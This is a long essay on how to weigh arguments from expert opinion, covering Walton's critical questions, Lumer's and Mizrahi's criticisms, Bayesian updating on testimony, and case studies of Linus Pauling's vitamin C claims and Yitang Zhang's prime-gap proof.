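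*Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* describes the difference between the two approaches as "incorrect authority" against "incorrect appeal". Walton mainly examines whether the expert's claim is reliable, while the pragma-dialecticians examine what the speaker is doing by citing it. Their account explains how the same quotation from a specialist can be a fair answer to a patient but an evasion in a seminar where everyone has the data. It helps less in deciding whom to believe. Two people who trusted Lysenko could have had a polite, orderly discussion and still reached false conclusions about genes. A listener therefore has reason to ask Walton's questions about the expert and to notice when a speaker is citing the expert to avoid giving reasons.

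### Lumer's criticism

The philosopher Christoph Lumer accepts that Walton's questions are useful but denies that the scheme shows why anyone should believe the conclusion. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer (2016) points out that the scheme contains no premise about how often experts are right, so nothing in it connects "E says A" to "A is true".

The conclusion also varies between Walton's publications, and even within the 2008 handbook. Sometimes it is "A is true", sometimes "A may plausibly be taken to be true" and sometimes "plausibly A". These are different claims, and "plausibly" doesn't specify how likely A is. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an earthquake after an expert has called the area safe needs to know whether the remaining risk is one in ten or one in a million.

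Lumer also objects to the questions. The field question checks a premise already in the scheme, the reliability question adds a premise the scheme left out, and the question about other experts prompts the listener to look for contrary information. He also thinks Walton makes an argument's success depend too much on the listener. A weak argument doesn't become stronger because the listener is too shy to object, and a reader can assess an argument by someone who died centuries ago.

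Lumer's replacement is a calculation of probability:

- S is an expert in a subject.
- The claim belongs to that subject.
- S asserts the claim.
- When experts in a subject assert something within it, they are right about *w* percent of the time.
- The listener has no better relevant information than this.
- So the claim has a probability of *w* percent.

Walton had rejected an earlier proposal of this type. If two experts are each right 95 percent of the time, and one asserts A while the other denies it, then A and its opposite each seem to have a probability of 0.95, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Lumer replies that once the second expert has spoken, the premise that the listener has no better information is false, so the listener should use neither figure and recalculate from everything now known. This answers Walton's objection, but it leaves novices without a conclusion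 when experts disagree, which is when they most need one.

Walton's side has other replies. Carneades already sorts the critical questions by who must answer them, although Lumer notes that the handbook's list does not. As for the missing premise, Walton thinks it is generally reasonable to presume that an expert is right unless evidence suggests otherwise, and that this presumption is neither a strict law nor a statistic. In *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, Walton (2005) asks what could justify a scheme. In a later article, he and Giovanni Sartor answer that good schemes guide people with limited time and knowledge towards true beliefs and correct choices. That answer concedes much of Lumer's case, because whether trusting experts leads to true beliefs depends on how often they are right.

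Lumer's version also has a practical weakness, because listeners seldom know *w*. He allows them to estimate it, and says that it will differ between fields such as meteorology and physics, or between doctors in general and honest doctors. But to make such an estimate, listeners would have to answer Walton's questions about the expert's field, the expert's honesty and the basis for the opinion. The premise about better information also requires listeners to have looked for such information, and Walton's list suggests where to look. Lumer counts the scheme for expert opinion among those that need only simple additions.

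The two approaches are therefore easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, propose combining them by giving Walton's schemes a foundation in probability theory. One would then use the questions to identify what matters about an expert and the probabilities to express how much it matters. There is a separate dispute about how large those probabilities are. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi holds that experts do so little better than chance that all arguments from expert opinion are weak.

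### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

The American chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. In his 1970 best-seller, *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, he claimed that taking the vitamin regularly would prevent colds and make them milder. *Cold Comfort* (Tyrrell, 1971), a review in *Nature*, describes the book's opening, where Pauling reports that he and his wife had fewer and milder colds once they began taking large doses.

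Pauling also had better evidence than this. In *The significance of the evidence about ascorbic acid and the common cold* (1971), he combined four double-blind trials, in which neither the subjects nor the researchers knew who got vitamin C and who got a placebo. He calculated that if the vitamin did nothing, chance would produce a difference in total illness this large only about 22 times in a million.

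Pauling's estimate of the size of the benefit came mainly from one of the four trials, which Ritzel had carried out at a children's ski school in the Swiss Alps. *Pauling's meta-analyses (1971a,b)* (Hemilä, 2012) reports that children who took a gram of vitamin C a day had 45 percent fewer colds than the others and that their colds were 31 percent shorter, so they spent 61 percent fewer days ill. The trial was well designed, but Pauling applied its result to schoolchildren and adults everywhere. His tiny probability showed that the vitamin had very likely helped people in the trials, but not that it would help as much for people who weren't skiing in the cold every day.

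Vitamin C did much less for them. *Vitamin C and Infections* reports the combined result of the six largest trials that used at least a gram a day. People taking the vitamin caught colds 0.99 times as often as people taking a placebo, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04, so there was no sign of a useful preventive effect. The ski school turned out to be a special case. *Vitamin C*, a review of the vitamin's use against infections, reports that colds fell by 52 percent in five trials with 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises.

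Regular doses also shortened colds slightly, by 7.7 percent in adults and 14.2 percent in children, according to *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA*. For an adult with a week-long cold, that is about half a day. Hemilä concludes that Pauling was right that vitamin C affects colds but far too optimistic about the size of the effect. He adds that researchers ran most of the later trials because Pauling had made the subject popular.

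Pauling's claims about cancer rested on weaker evidence. He and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron compared 100 terminal patients who had received large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who had not, and reported that the treated patients lived longer. *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* lists problems with the comparison, including that it relied on past cases and was not blinded, and that the patients may already have been short of the vitamin. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic then ran two randomised trials of 10 grams a day by mouth, one with 123 patients and one with 100. *Clinical efficacy and safety of oral and intravenous vitamin C use* reports no improvement in symptoms or survival in either trial.

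Pauling's defenders have two replies. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* points out that the US National Institutes of Health rejected every application Pauling and Cameron made for money to run randomised trials. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* adds that Cameron had started his patients on injections, which raise the level of the vitamin in the blood much further than tablets do. The Mayo trials are therefore strong evidence against tablets but don't settle whether injections work. But neither reply makes the original comparison good evidence that the treatment worked.

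A reader in the 1970s could have put Walton's questions to Pauling's claims:

| Question | Answer in Pauling's case |
|---|---|
| Expertise | One of the leading chemists of his time |
| Field | Chemistry, whereas the claims were about preventing and treating disease |
| Opinion | His statistics supported "some effect in these trials", and he claimed a large effect for everyone |
| Trustworthiness | Vitamin manufacturers funded his campaign |
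| Consistency | Most physicians and nutrition authorities disagreed |
| Backup evidence | Four controlled trials for colds, an unrandomised comparison for cancer |

The field and consistency questions would have been the easiest way to spot the problem, since neither requires any medical knowledge. Pauling himself answered the consistency question in *Ascorbic Acid and the Common Cold*, where he wrote that physicians, authorities on nutrition and official bodies had not generally shared the popular belief in vitamin C. The money is harder to interpret, because he took the vitamin himself and seems to have believed what he said.

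Asking about the evidence would have flagged the cancer claim but might have reassured a reader about colds. Four double-blind trials sound like good evidence, and a reader would have had to know something about clinical research to worry about the ski school. The alarms also could not show which parts of Pauling's view were wrong. The medical consensus at the time was that vitamin C did nothing except prevent scurvy, and the later trials count against that view too.

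### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019), a paper about experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence, opens with the example of Pauling. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks one or both in the new field but forms a confident opinion anyway. Pauling's mistake was to be so sure of what the vitamin C trials showed. He did nothing wrong by reading them, since investigating another field's questions is not in itself trespassing.

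The boundaries are often hard to see, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four. Similarly, a chemist knows a good deal about the vitamin C molecule, but judging whether it prevents colds also requires knowledge of diets, infections and clinical trials.

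Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field should become less confident unless they have a good defence. They might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He thinks these defences seldom succeed. An outsider is badly placed to judge that a whole field is worthless, and if someone's evidence settled a question, the experts would probably not still be arguing about it.

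Ballantyne expects trespassers to rely most often on the claim that their skills carry over, so he turns to psychological research on whether they do. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target, which appears to be where it isn't because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned about refraction adjusted in fewer shots than boys who had not. The new task closely resembled the old one, and skills carry over less reliably as situations become less alike. People can also apply a familiar method where it doesn't belong. When experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, about three quarters of the children gave a number.

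Pauling may have made a more sophisticated version of the children's mistake. He used exponential formulas to describe how the benefit of vitamin C grows with the dose, taking the constants from the ski-school trial. He had the mathematical skill to fit the curve but did not consider the ski-school children's diet. Hemilä points out that they may have had too little vitamin C in their food, in which case a much smaller dose might have helped them as much and the formulas would be meaningless.

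As a remedy, Ballantyne suggests that researchers work with people from the other field who can criticise their conclusions. Pauling did work with a surgeon, Cameron, on cancer, but Cameron already believed in the treatment. A collaborator is a useful check only if they know what other specialists would object to and are willing to say it.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith objects that the idea of trespassing gives established experts too much power, and he asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. This is a fair worry about vitamin C, because physicians had shown little interest in the trials that Pauling collected. Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they also have a good sense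 of how and to whom to defer. By that standard, Pauling was entitled to challenge the doctors' consensus about colds, but he should have taken their reasons for doubt more seriously before advising the public.

### Calling a sound appeal a fallacy

People who have learned that an appeal to authority can be a fallacy may start to see the fallacy whenever someone mentions an expert. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, describe research in which those who dismissed scientists' opinions mostly lacked basic knowledge of scientific method, while people who understood the method well were more willing to trust scientists. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the idea that people distrust experts because they understand science better than others do.

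Anyone who calls an appeal to authority a fallacy should be able to say what is wrong with it. Suppose a cancer specialist tells a patient that vitamin C tablets do not prolong life, and the patient replies, "That's just an appeal to authority." The specialist is speaking about her own field and can point to the Mayo Clinic trials. If the patient thinks she is biased or that other specialists disagree, he needs evidence. Otherwise he is using the label to end the discussion.

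A faulty appeal can also have a true conclusion. In 1970, a doctor who told patients that vitamin C would not prevent their colds was right in most cases, but the argument was poor if the only reason the doctor gave was that the medical profession thought so.

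## How much an expert's word should change a belief

Walton's questions can help a listener find reasons for and against trusting an expert, but they don't show how to combine those reasons with what the listener already believed. Someone who had put all of the questions to Linus Pauling in 1970 would still not have known how confident to be that vitamin C prevents colds. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, lets the listener combine the two by treating the expert's statement like any other piece of evidence.

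### Bayes' rule and a worked example

To use the rule, a listener needs a prior, which is how probable the claim seemed before the expert spoke. The listener also needs to know how often the expert endorses such claims when they are true and how often when they are false.

In an example with invented figures, an expert endorses 90 percent of the true claims put to her and 20 percent of the false ones. She endorses a claim that a listener had thought 20 percent likely. Out of 1,000 such claims, about 200 are true, and she endorses 180 of them. The other 800 are false, and she endorses 160 of those. So 180 of her 340 endorsements are for true claims, and the listener should now think the claim about 53 percent likely.

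The arithmetic is shorter with odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The expert is 90/20, or 4.5, times more likely to endorse a claim if it is true than if it is false, and this number is the likelihood ratio of her endorsement. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 gives 4.5 to 4, which is again about 53 percent. If P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(she endorses it | it is true) / P(she endorses it | it is false)

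How often an expert endorses false claims matters as much as how often she endorses true ones. An expert who endorsed 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones would have a ratio of 1, and her endorsement would not change the listener's belief. If she endorsed only 1 percent of false claims, her ratio would be 90, and her endorsement would raise the listener's confidence from 20 percent to 96. A refusal to endorse is also evidence, because the expert in the example declines to endorse 10 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones. Her refusal lowers the listener's confidence from 20 percent to about 3.

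Now suppose she endorses a claim that the listener had thought only 1 percent likely. Of 1,000 such claims, she endorses 9 of the 10 that are true and 198 of the 990 that are false. Only 9 of her 207 endorsements are correct, so the probability rises to about 4 percent. She is as competent as before, but the claim is still very likely false. An expert's endorsement would need a likelihood ratio above 99 to make such a claim more likely than not.

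A listener can therefore consistently think highly of a scientist and still disbelieve a surprising thing she says. Even if she endorses 90 percent of true claims, the share of her endorsed claims that are true depends heavily on how plausible they were to begin with, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Ignoring her would still be a mistake, because a rise in a claim's probability from 1 to 4 percent may be reason enough to test it if the test is cheap and the claim is important.

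The example also shows a difficulty with Lumer's version of the argument from expert opinion, which relies on the percentage of an expert's assertions that are true. Here that percentage is 53 for one group of claims and 4 for the surprising ones, so a listener who used the expert's average over all claims would trust her too much on the surprising ones. Bayes' rule also resolves Walton's puzzle about two experts who are each right 95 percent of the time and contradict each other. If they are equally accurate and reached their views independently, one expert's assertion multiplies the odds by 19 and the other's divides them by 19, which leaves the listener with the prior odds.

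In practice, the listener rarely knows these numbers. Research is needed to measure how accurate experts are in different fields, and the likelihood ratio can also change with the claim. A scientist who knows that a surprising announcement could ruin her reputation may check it more carefully than a routine one, which would raise the ratio, though the prospect of fame might lower it.

### What a surprising claim reveals about the speaker

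The listener in the example knew exactly how reliable the expert was. Real listeners are unsure, so a surprising claim gives them some evidence about the speaker as well as about the world. In a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable speaker always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, as if by flipping a coin. Suppose a listener is 90 percent sure that a speaker is reliable, and the speaker asserts something the listener thought 1 percent likely. By Bayes' rule, the listener should end up 16 percent sure of the claim and only 15 percent sure that the speaker is reliable, because a reliable speaker would rarely make such a claim, while an unreliable one would make it half the time. In practice, trust should usually fall less than this, because even bad scientists don't choose their claims at random.

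People seem to react in this way, though less dramatically. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate speakers' reliability from 0 to 10, before and after hearing them make a claim. Surprising claims, such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on average. In a replication with 79 people, they fell by only 0.2 points, which was too uncertain to show whether there was an effect. In a further experiment, which never mentioned reliability, 416 people heard a speaker make two claims and rated only how convincing the second was. Their ratings were 0.64 points lower when the first claim had been surprising than when it had been expected.

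Listeners can reasonably trust a speaker less for making an implausible claim if their own prior belief about the claim is reasonable. If that belief is badly wrong, they will lose trust in the experts who could correct it. Collins and colleagues suggest that this may help drive political groups apart, since each side takes the other's statements as further evidence that the other is unreliable.

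### Expertise and trustworthiness

"Reliability" covers both knowing the answer and being willing to give it. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (2016), the psychologists Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn, Jens Koed Madsen and Anne Hsu separated the two in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts influence others and probabilities show how strongly. In their network, what a speaker says depends on whether the claim is true and whether the speaker is an expert and is trustworthy. Madsen and Pilditch (2018), in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, describe expertise as the capability to give accurate information and trustworthiness as the intention to give it. The model treats the two as independent, so learning that someone is an expert doesn't change the estimate of their honesty.

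Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, explain how the parts fit together. Experts have accurate beliefs and non-experts have random ones. Trustworthy speakers say what they believe, and untrustworthy speakers say the opposite. An honest expert's word is therefore evidence for a claim, and a lying expert's word is evidence against it. A listener who isn't sure which kind of speaker they are hearing averages over the possibilities. With S for the speaker's statement, H for the claim being true, E for expert and T for trustworthy, the calculation is:

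P(S | H) = P(S | H, E, T) P(E) P(T) + P(S | H, E, not T) P(E) P(not T) + P(S | H, not E, T) P(not E) P(T) + P(S | H, not E, not T) P(not E) P(not T)

The listener repeats the calculation assuming the claim is false, then divides the first result by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

Harris and his colleagues tested the model with short written dialogues in which one character told another what an expert had said. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how convinced a character should be. The experts were fictitious, and the dialogues described them in abstract, all-or-nothing terms, such as completely trustworthy or completely untrustworthy. The model accounted for roughly 80 to 90 percent of the variation in average ratings across versions of the dialogue.

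That is a close match, but the researchers had fitted some of the model's numbers to the answers, which makes a close match easier to get. The answers were also noisier when another character disagreed with the expert. The team suggested that expertise and trustworthiness might replace Walton's longer list when nobody else is in the conversation, but this excludes the cases where listeners most need help.

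*Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016) tested the model more strictly, without fitting it to people's judgments. In the summer of 2015, Madsen asked 252 Americans how expert and trustworthy they thought five presidential candidates were. He then used each person's answers to predict how they would judge an unnamed policy that a candidate had supported or attacked. The predictions explained 82 percent of the variation in group averages, but only 46 percent of the variation in individual judgments of supported policies and 32 percent for attacked ones. When 511 other people heard from two candidates in turn, the figure for individuals fell below 20 percent. The order of the candidates also affected judgments in three of four comparisons, although under the model it should not.

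Madsen also asked participants how likely different kinds of speaker would be to support a policy that was in fact good, and one that was in fact bad. The likelihood ratios below follow from their average answers.

| Speaker | Supports a good policy | Supports a bad policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 80% | 23% | 3.6 |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Untrustworthy expert | 35% | 60% | 0.58 |
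| Untrustworthy non-expert | 18% | 71% | 0.25 |

On these figures, a trustworthy expert's support raises a probability from 50 percent to 78 percent. Support from someone who is certainly an expert but has only an even chance of being honest raises it to 58 percent, about as much as support from an honest non-expert. Doubts about honesty can therefore cancel most of the value of expertise. Parents who learned about the lawyers' payments to Andrew Wakefield had good reason to give his word much less weight, even if they didn't doubt his medical training.

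The bottom row is odd because someone who knows nothing about a subject can't reliably steer people away from the truth. An ignorant liar should therefore have a ratio of about 1, but participants treated this speaker as the most misleading of all. Perhaps they counted "untrustworthy" and "not an expert" as two faults and added them together. Madsen's predictions used these same answers, so their success shows that people reason consistently from their assumptions about speakers, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are right.

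Harris's model also leaves out bias, since it gives a speaker the same chance of lying whatever the claim. Young and de‐Wit had 145 British participants read statements about a government's policies in an imaginary country. Some speakers headed policy research institutes and others were construction workers, and most had a party they normally supported. Participants found a speaker more persuasive when the statement went against the speaker's own side, which Harris's model cannot predict. Young and de‐Wit's own model, which adds bias, explained 95 percent of the variation in average answers without any fitting to the data.

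An expert's bias affects how much their word should change a belief. A researcher paid by a vitamin manufacturer may well praise vitamin C whether or not it works, so the praise has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should barely change a reader's belief. The same researcher would rarely report that the vitamin had failed unless it had, so that report would be strong evidence that it doesn't work.

In most of these experiments, the character who heard the expert had no opinion beforehand. People who already have one may behave differently. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* describes five studies in which people gave economists' opinions on economic questions no more weight than the general public's until the experimenters made them realise how little they knew. A listener who overestimates their own knowledge starts with too confident a prior,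 so even a correct use of Bayes' rule will move them too little.

### When an argument makes the speaker's standing irrelevant

Experts usually give reasons as well as opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning, considers how to weigh the two together in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a man called Arthur who hears one surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and another from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Arthur thinks the geologist's statement is 90 percent likely to be true and the boy's 10 percent. Both then give him full technical arguments that are equally good, and the references check out. If Arthur can follow the arguments, he should now think the geologist's statement at most slightly more likely than the boy's.

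The quality of an argument still matters when a listener knows the speaker's expertise. If one speaker gives a good argument and another gives a bad one, the good argument should remain more convincing after the listener learns that both speakers are physicists, or that both are clowns. But once the listener has the whole argument, knowing who made it adds little.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. When it is on, there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. This is what it means for the sprinkler to "screen off" the night.

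Expert opinion can be part of a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts believe the claim because they have seen the evidence. Someone who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that there is probably good evidence. Someone who already has the evidence doesn't need that inference:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

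The equation holds if the expert's belief depends on the truth only through the argument, and if the listener knows the whole argument and can judge how strongly it supports the claim. Given the argument, the expert would then be as likely to endorse the claim if it were false as if it were true. The likelihood ratio of 4.5 in the earlier example would drop to 1, and a listener who still multiplied by 4.5 would be counting the evidence twice.

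Listeners seldom have the whole argument. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that full technical cases are rare and that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Some steps are also hard to write down, because an expert may judge them by an intuition that took thirty years to develop. A good expert is also more likely to know of any opposing evidence, which a listener can't discover by studying the supporting evidence.

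Yudkowsky would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. But he thinks a strong argument easily outweighs that advantage. He mentions that he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and that the algebra was enough to settle the question.

Even a complete argument may rest on data that the reader can't inspect. Collins and colleagues distinguish between endorsing a claim and passing on evidence for it. A doctor may know exactly what a positive blood test means, but should still be less confident in the diagnosis if the laboratory has mixed up samples before. Similarly, a physicist could follow every inference in Hardwig's charmed-particle example and still have to trust the reported count of events. In such cases, readers may not need to rely on a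 scientist's skill at interpretation, but they still depend on the scientist's honesty and care.

Finally, the reader has to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Otherwise, Yudkowsky says, technical arguments are "just impressive noises", and how much to believe them depends heavily on who is making them. People do judge by the speaker when they can't evaluate a claim themselves. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites research by Hoogeveen and colleagues, who found that people in many cultures thought an obscure statement more credible when it came from a scientist than when it came from a spiritual guru.

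Deciding how much to defer is harder when readers understand only part of an argument. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that people in this position tend to trust authority too much. In 2024 another commenter argued the opposite, that popular cranks win debates because their listeners wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. Someone who understands most of an argument may still miss a single flaw that can ruin it. The studies of economic opinions support the commenter's worry, since people who overrate their knowledge will also overrate their ability to judge arguments. Someone who follows half of an argument should usually give the expert's endorsement less weight than before, but still some.

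### Yitang Zhang and the gaps between primes

Mathematical proofs come closest to meeting Yudkowsky's condition, because the whole argument is on the page and needs no data. In April 2013 the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, received a paper from Yitang Zhang, a lecturer in his fifties at the University of New Hampshire. He taught undergraduate calculus and graduate number theory, according to the university's *UNH Mathematician's Proof Is Breakthrough Toward Centuries-Old Problem* (2013). He had earlier worked as an accountant and in a Subway sandwich shop. "Nobody knew him," the mathematician Peter Sarnak says in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang’s Spectacular Mathematical Journey*.

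The paper concerned the twin prime conjecture, which is that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly two, like 17 and 19. Zhang proved a weaker result, that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed limit.

An editor had good reason to doubt Zhang's proof at first. Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013) notes that editors of prominent journals often receive grandiose claims from obscure authors. Zhang's paper stood out because he wrote clearly and had a complete command of earlier work. A specialist could see both in the paper itself, long before checking the proof.

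John Friedlander, one of the two referees, describes the review in *Prime Numbers*. On 24 April he told the editor, "At first glance this looks serious." Several other experts thought the proof might be right, but each suggested that someone else check it. Friedlander and his colleague Henryk Iwaniec at first refused too, then agreed on 4 May. They spent very long days going through every line, and within a week they reported that the proof was correct. The journal accepted the paper about three weeks after Zhang submitted it.

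Few people could have judged Zhang's proof better than Friedlander and Iwaniec, who had helped develop one of the main results he extended, on how evenly primes are spread among certain sequences of numbers. Once they had checked the proof, his job title was no further evidence of whether the theorem was true. Before that, an author's standing could still have affected whether anyone spent a week reading 55 difficult pages.

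Zhang lacked a reputation, but he fits Goldman's definition of an expert. He had been a star student at Peking University and had a doctorate from Purdue. His case therefore shows that a checkable argument can make up for obscurity. It gives little reason to expect correct proofs from people without training.

The referees' verdict was itself an expert opinion. Goldston (2013), in *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, called the paper "detailed and precise" but warned that mathematicians would need to examine it widely, probably for a few months, before accepting it completely. That autumn James Maynard used a simpler method to prove that the gaps are bounded. His proof did not need the most advanced part of Zhang's, so the main conclusion would have stood even if the referees had missed an error in that part.

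Most people who believe the theorem could not follow either proof. Zhang's obscurity stopped mattering to them because two leading specialists said he was right.

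## Where expert judgement is reliable and where it is not

To work out a likelihood ratio for an expert's word, a listener needs to know roughly how often such experts are right. Psychologists have measured this in many professions and sometimes found low accuracy. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (2013), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi concludes from these findings that people should have very little confidence, if any, in expert opinion.

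### Mizrahi's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- An appeal to expert opinion is weak unless the fact that an expert says P makes P significantly more likely to be true.
- Studies of expert performance show that it does not.
- So appeals to expert opinion are weak.

Mizrahi calls an argument "weak" when it gives its conclusion little or no support, which is worse than being defeasible, and he counts weak arguments as fallacies. To defend the first premise, he asks whether anyone would trust a watch that gave the right time only 55 percent of the time. Although his title suggests a broader target, he means only cases where the truth of P is unknown and the expert's say-so is the only reason to accept it. He sets aside appeals to agreement among experts, and cases where the listener also knows that there is evidence for the expert's view.

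The watch is a misleading comparison because a percentage of correct answers means little until one knows how many answers were possible. A twelve-hour dial can show 720 different minutes, so someone guessing the time to the minute would be right about once in 720 tries. A watch that was right 55 percent of the time would be far better than a guess. If its errors were spread evenly over the other 719 minutes, its reading would have a likelihood ratio of about 880. On a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally likely, an expert who is right 55 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

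Mizrahi supports the second premise with studies of several professions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political and economic forecasters did only slightly better than chance. Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, found that therapy from clinical psychologists worked no better than therapy from people without their training. Senior physicians predicted elderly patients' wishes about end-of-life care no better than interns did. Mizrahi also cites the journalist David Freedman, who writes in his 2010 book *Wrong* that about one diagnosis in 12 is wrong enough to risk serious harm, that professionals' tax returns contain errors more often than amateurs' do, and that researchers reject about two thirds of the findings in top medical journals within a few years.

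Much of this evidence does not support the premise. One dangerously wrong diagnosis in 12 is far from a coin toss, although that figure leaves out smaller mistakes. The tax study compares professionals with amateurs, who do not fill in their returns at random. Dawes's finding is about how well psychologists treat patients, not whether what they say is true. The interns were also doctors, and both groups were guessing at a patient's wishes, which medical school does not teach. Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, agrees with a critic that the rejected journal findings don't support the premise, because researchers back their published findings with data, not their own authority. Tetlock's study is the strongest evidence left.

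### Tetlock's forecasters

In the 1980s, Tetlock began recruiting people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from 284 of them, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For a typical question, an expert gave separate probabilities that something such as a country's economic growth or political freedom would stay about the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock then checked whether the things experts called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time, and whether they gave higher probabilities to what happened than to what did not.

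Tetlock found that most of the experts did worse than they would have by choosing among the three outcomes at random. About 15 percent of the events that they said had no chance of happening did happen, and about 25 percent of those they said were certain did not. Specialists were hardly better at forecasting in their own area than well-read people from outside it. Simple rules, such as assuming that the latest trend would continue, beat the experts, and formal statistical models did better still.

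The experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything by one big theory, but even they were less accurate than the statistical models. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. So when a political scientist predicts on television what a foreign government will do in five years, the speaker's expertise alone is little reason to believe it.

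Tetlock asked political scientists to predict the future, and chose questions whose answers were not obvious, so his results do not show that they know nothing about politics. If he had asked how a country elects its president or which parties were in its government, the specialists would have got nearly everything right and done much better than random guessing.

### Experts and statistical rules

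Psychologists were comparing experts with statistical models long before Tetlock. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as which students would do well or which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the professionals in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Professionals were clearly better in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in many of the others there was little difference.

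Mizrahi's example comes from Cook County Hospital in Chicago, where the head of medicine compared his emergency staff's judgement with a step-by-step procedure for patients with chest pain. The staff recognised 75 percent of heart attacks by their own judgement and 95 percent with the procedure. With the procedure, they were also much better at recognising patients who were not having a heart attack.

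A rule gives the same answer whenever it gets the same information, while a tired or distracted doctor may not. A rule can also use weak clues without giving them too much weight. But it can't account for facts its designers left out. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

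These comparisons give patients a good reason to prefer a tested rule to a doctor's unaided judgement when both are available. But the doctor's judgement still has value. At Cook County it was right three times out of four for heart attacks, and it was a cardiologist who had worked out the rule, using the records of earlier patients.

### Predictions, facts and two senses of "expert"

In *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, the philosopher Markus Seidel (2014) accepts Mizrahi's first premise but disputes the second. Experts make predictions, but they also report what their field has already established. A historian is much more likely to be right about when the last war began than about when the next one will. Since predictions are riskier than reports, a poor record with predictions does not show that the reports are unreliable. Seidel also points out that almost all of Mizrahi's evidence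 comes from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many causes interact. To generalise to all experts, Mizrahi would need similar studies of fields such as physics and chemistry.

Mizrahi replies that calling these fields special is a "no true Scotsman" move, which protects a claim about a group by excluding any counterexample from the group. Seidel did consider defining experts as people who are usually right, but he rejected the idea because no study could then show that experts are unreliable. His claim about fields, however, can be tested by checking whether chemists do better than economists. Mizrahi's point about Walton's scheme for expert opinion is stronger. The scheme applies to experts in any field, so bad results from economics do count against it as it stands, though they give no reason to distrust a chemist.

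Mizrahi also denies that his evidence is only about predictions. He adds a study in which clinical neuropsychologists failed to spot adolescents who were faking brain damage on standard tests, although the adolescents had been told little more than to be convincing. This is a failure of expert judgement about the present. He also adds a finding that experts were worse than non-experts at predicting how beginners would do at tasks such as assembling a LEGO set. This is less persuasive because someone can know a task well but have forgotten what it is like to be new to it, which is a reason to ask them about the task rather than about beginners.

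Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, argues that the two philosophers are mostly discussing different things. By "expert", Seidel means someone who knows the answers, while Mizrahi's studies tested people whom others take to know them. "Opinion" is ambiguous too. If it means a claim whose truth is unknown only to the listener, then most of what a teacher says in class counts as expert opinion. If it means a claim whose truth nobody knows, the expert can only guess or predict. Hinton thinks Mizrahi's evidence supports the more modest conclusion that an *apparent* expert's prediction is a weak reason to believe what it predicts.

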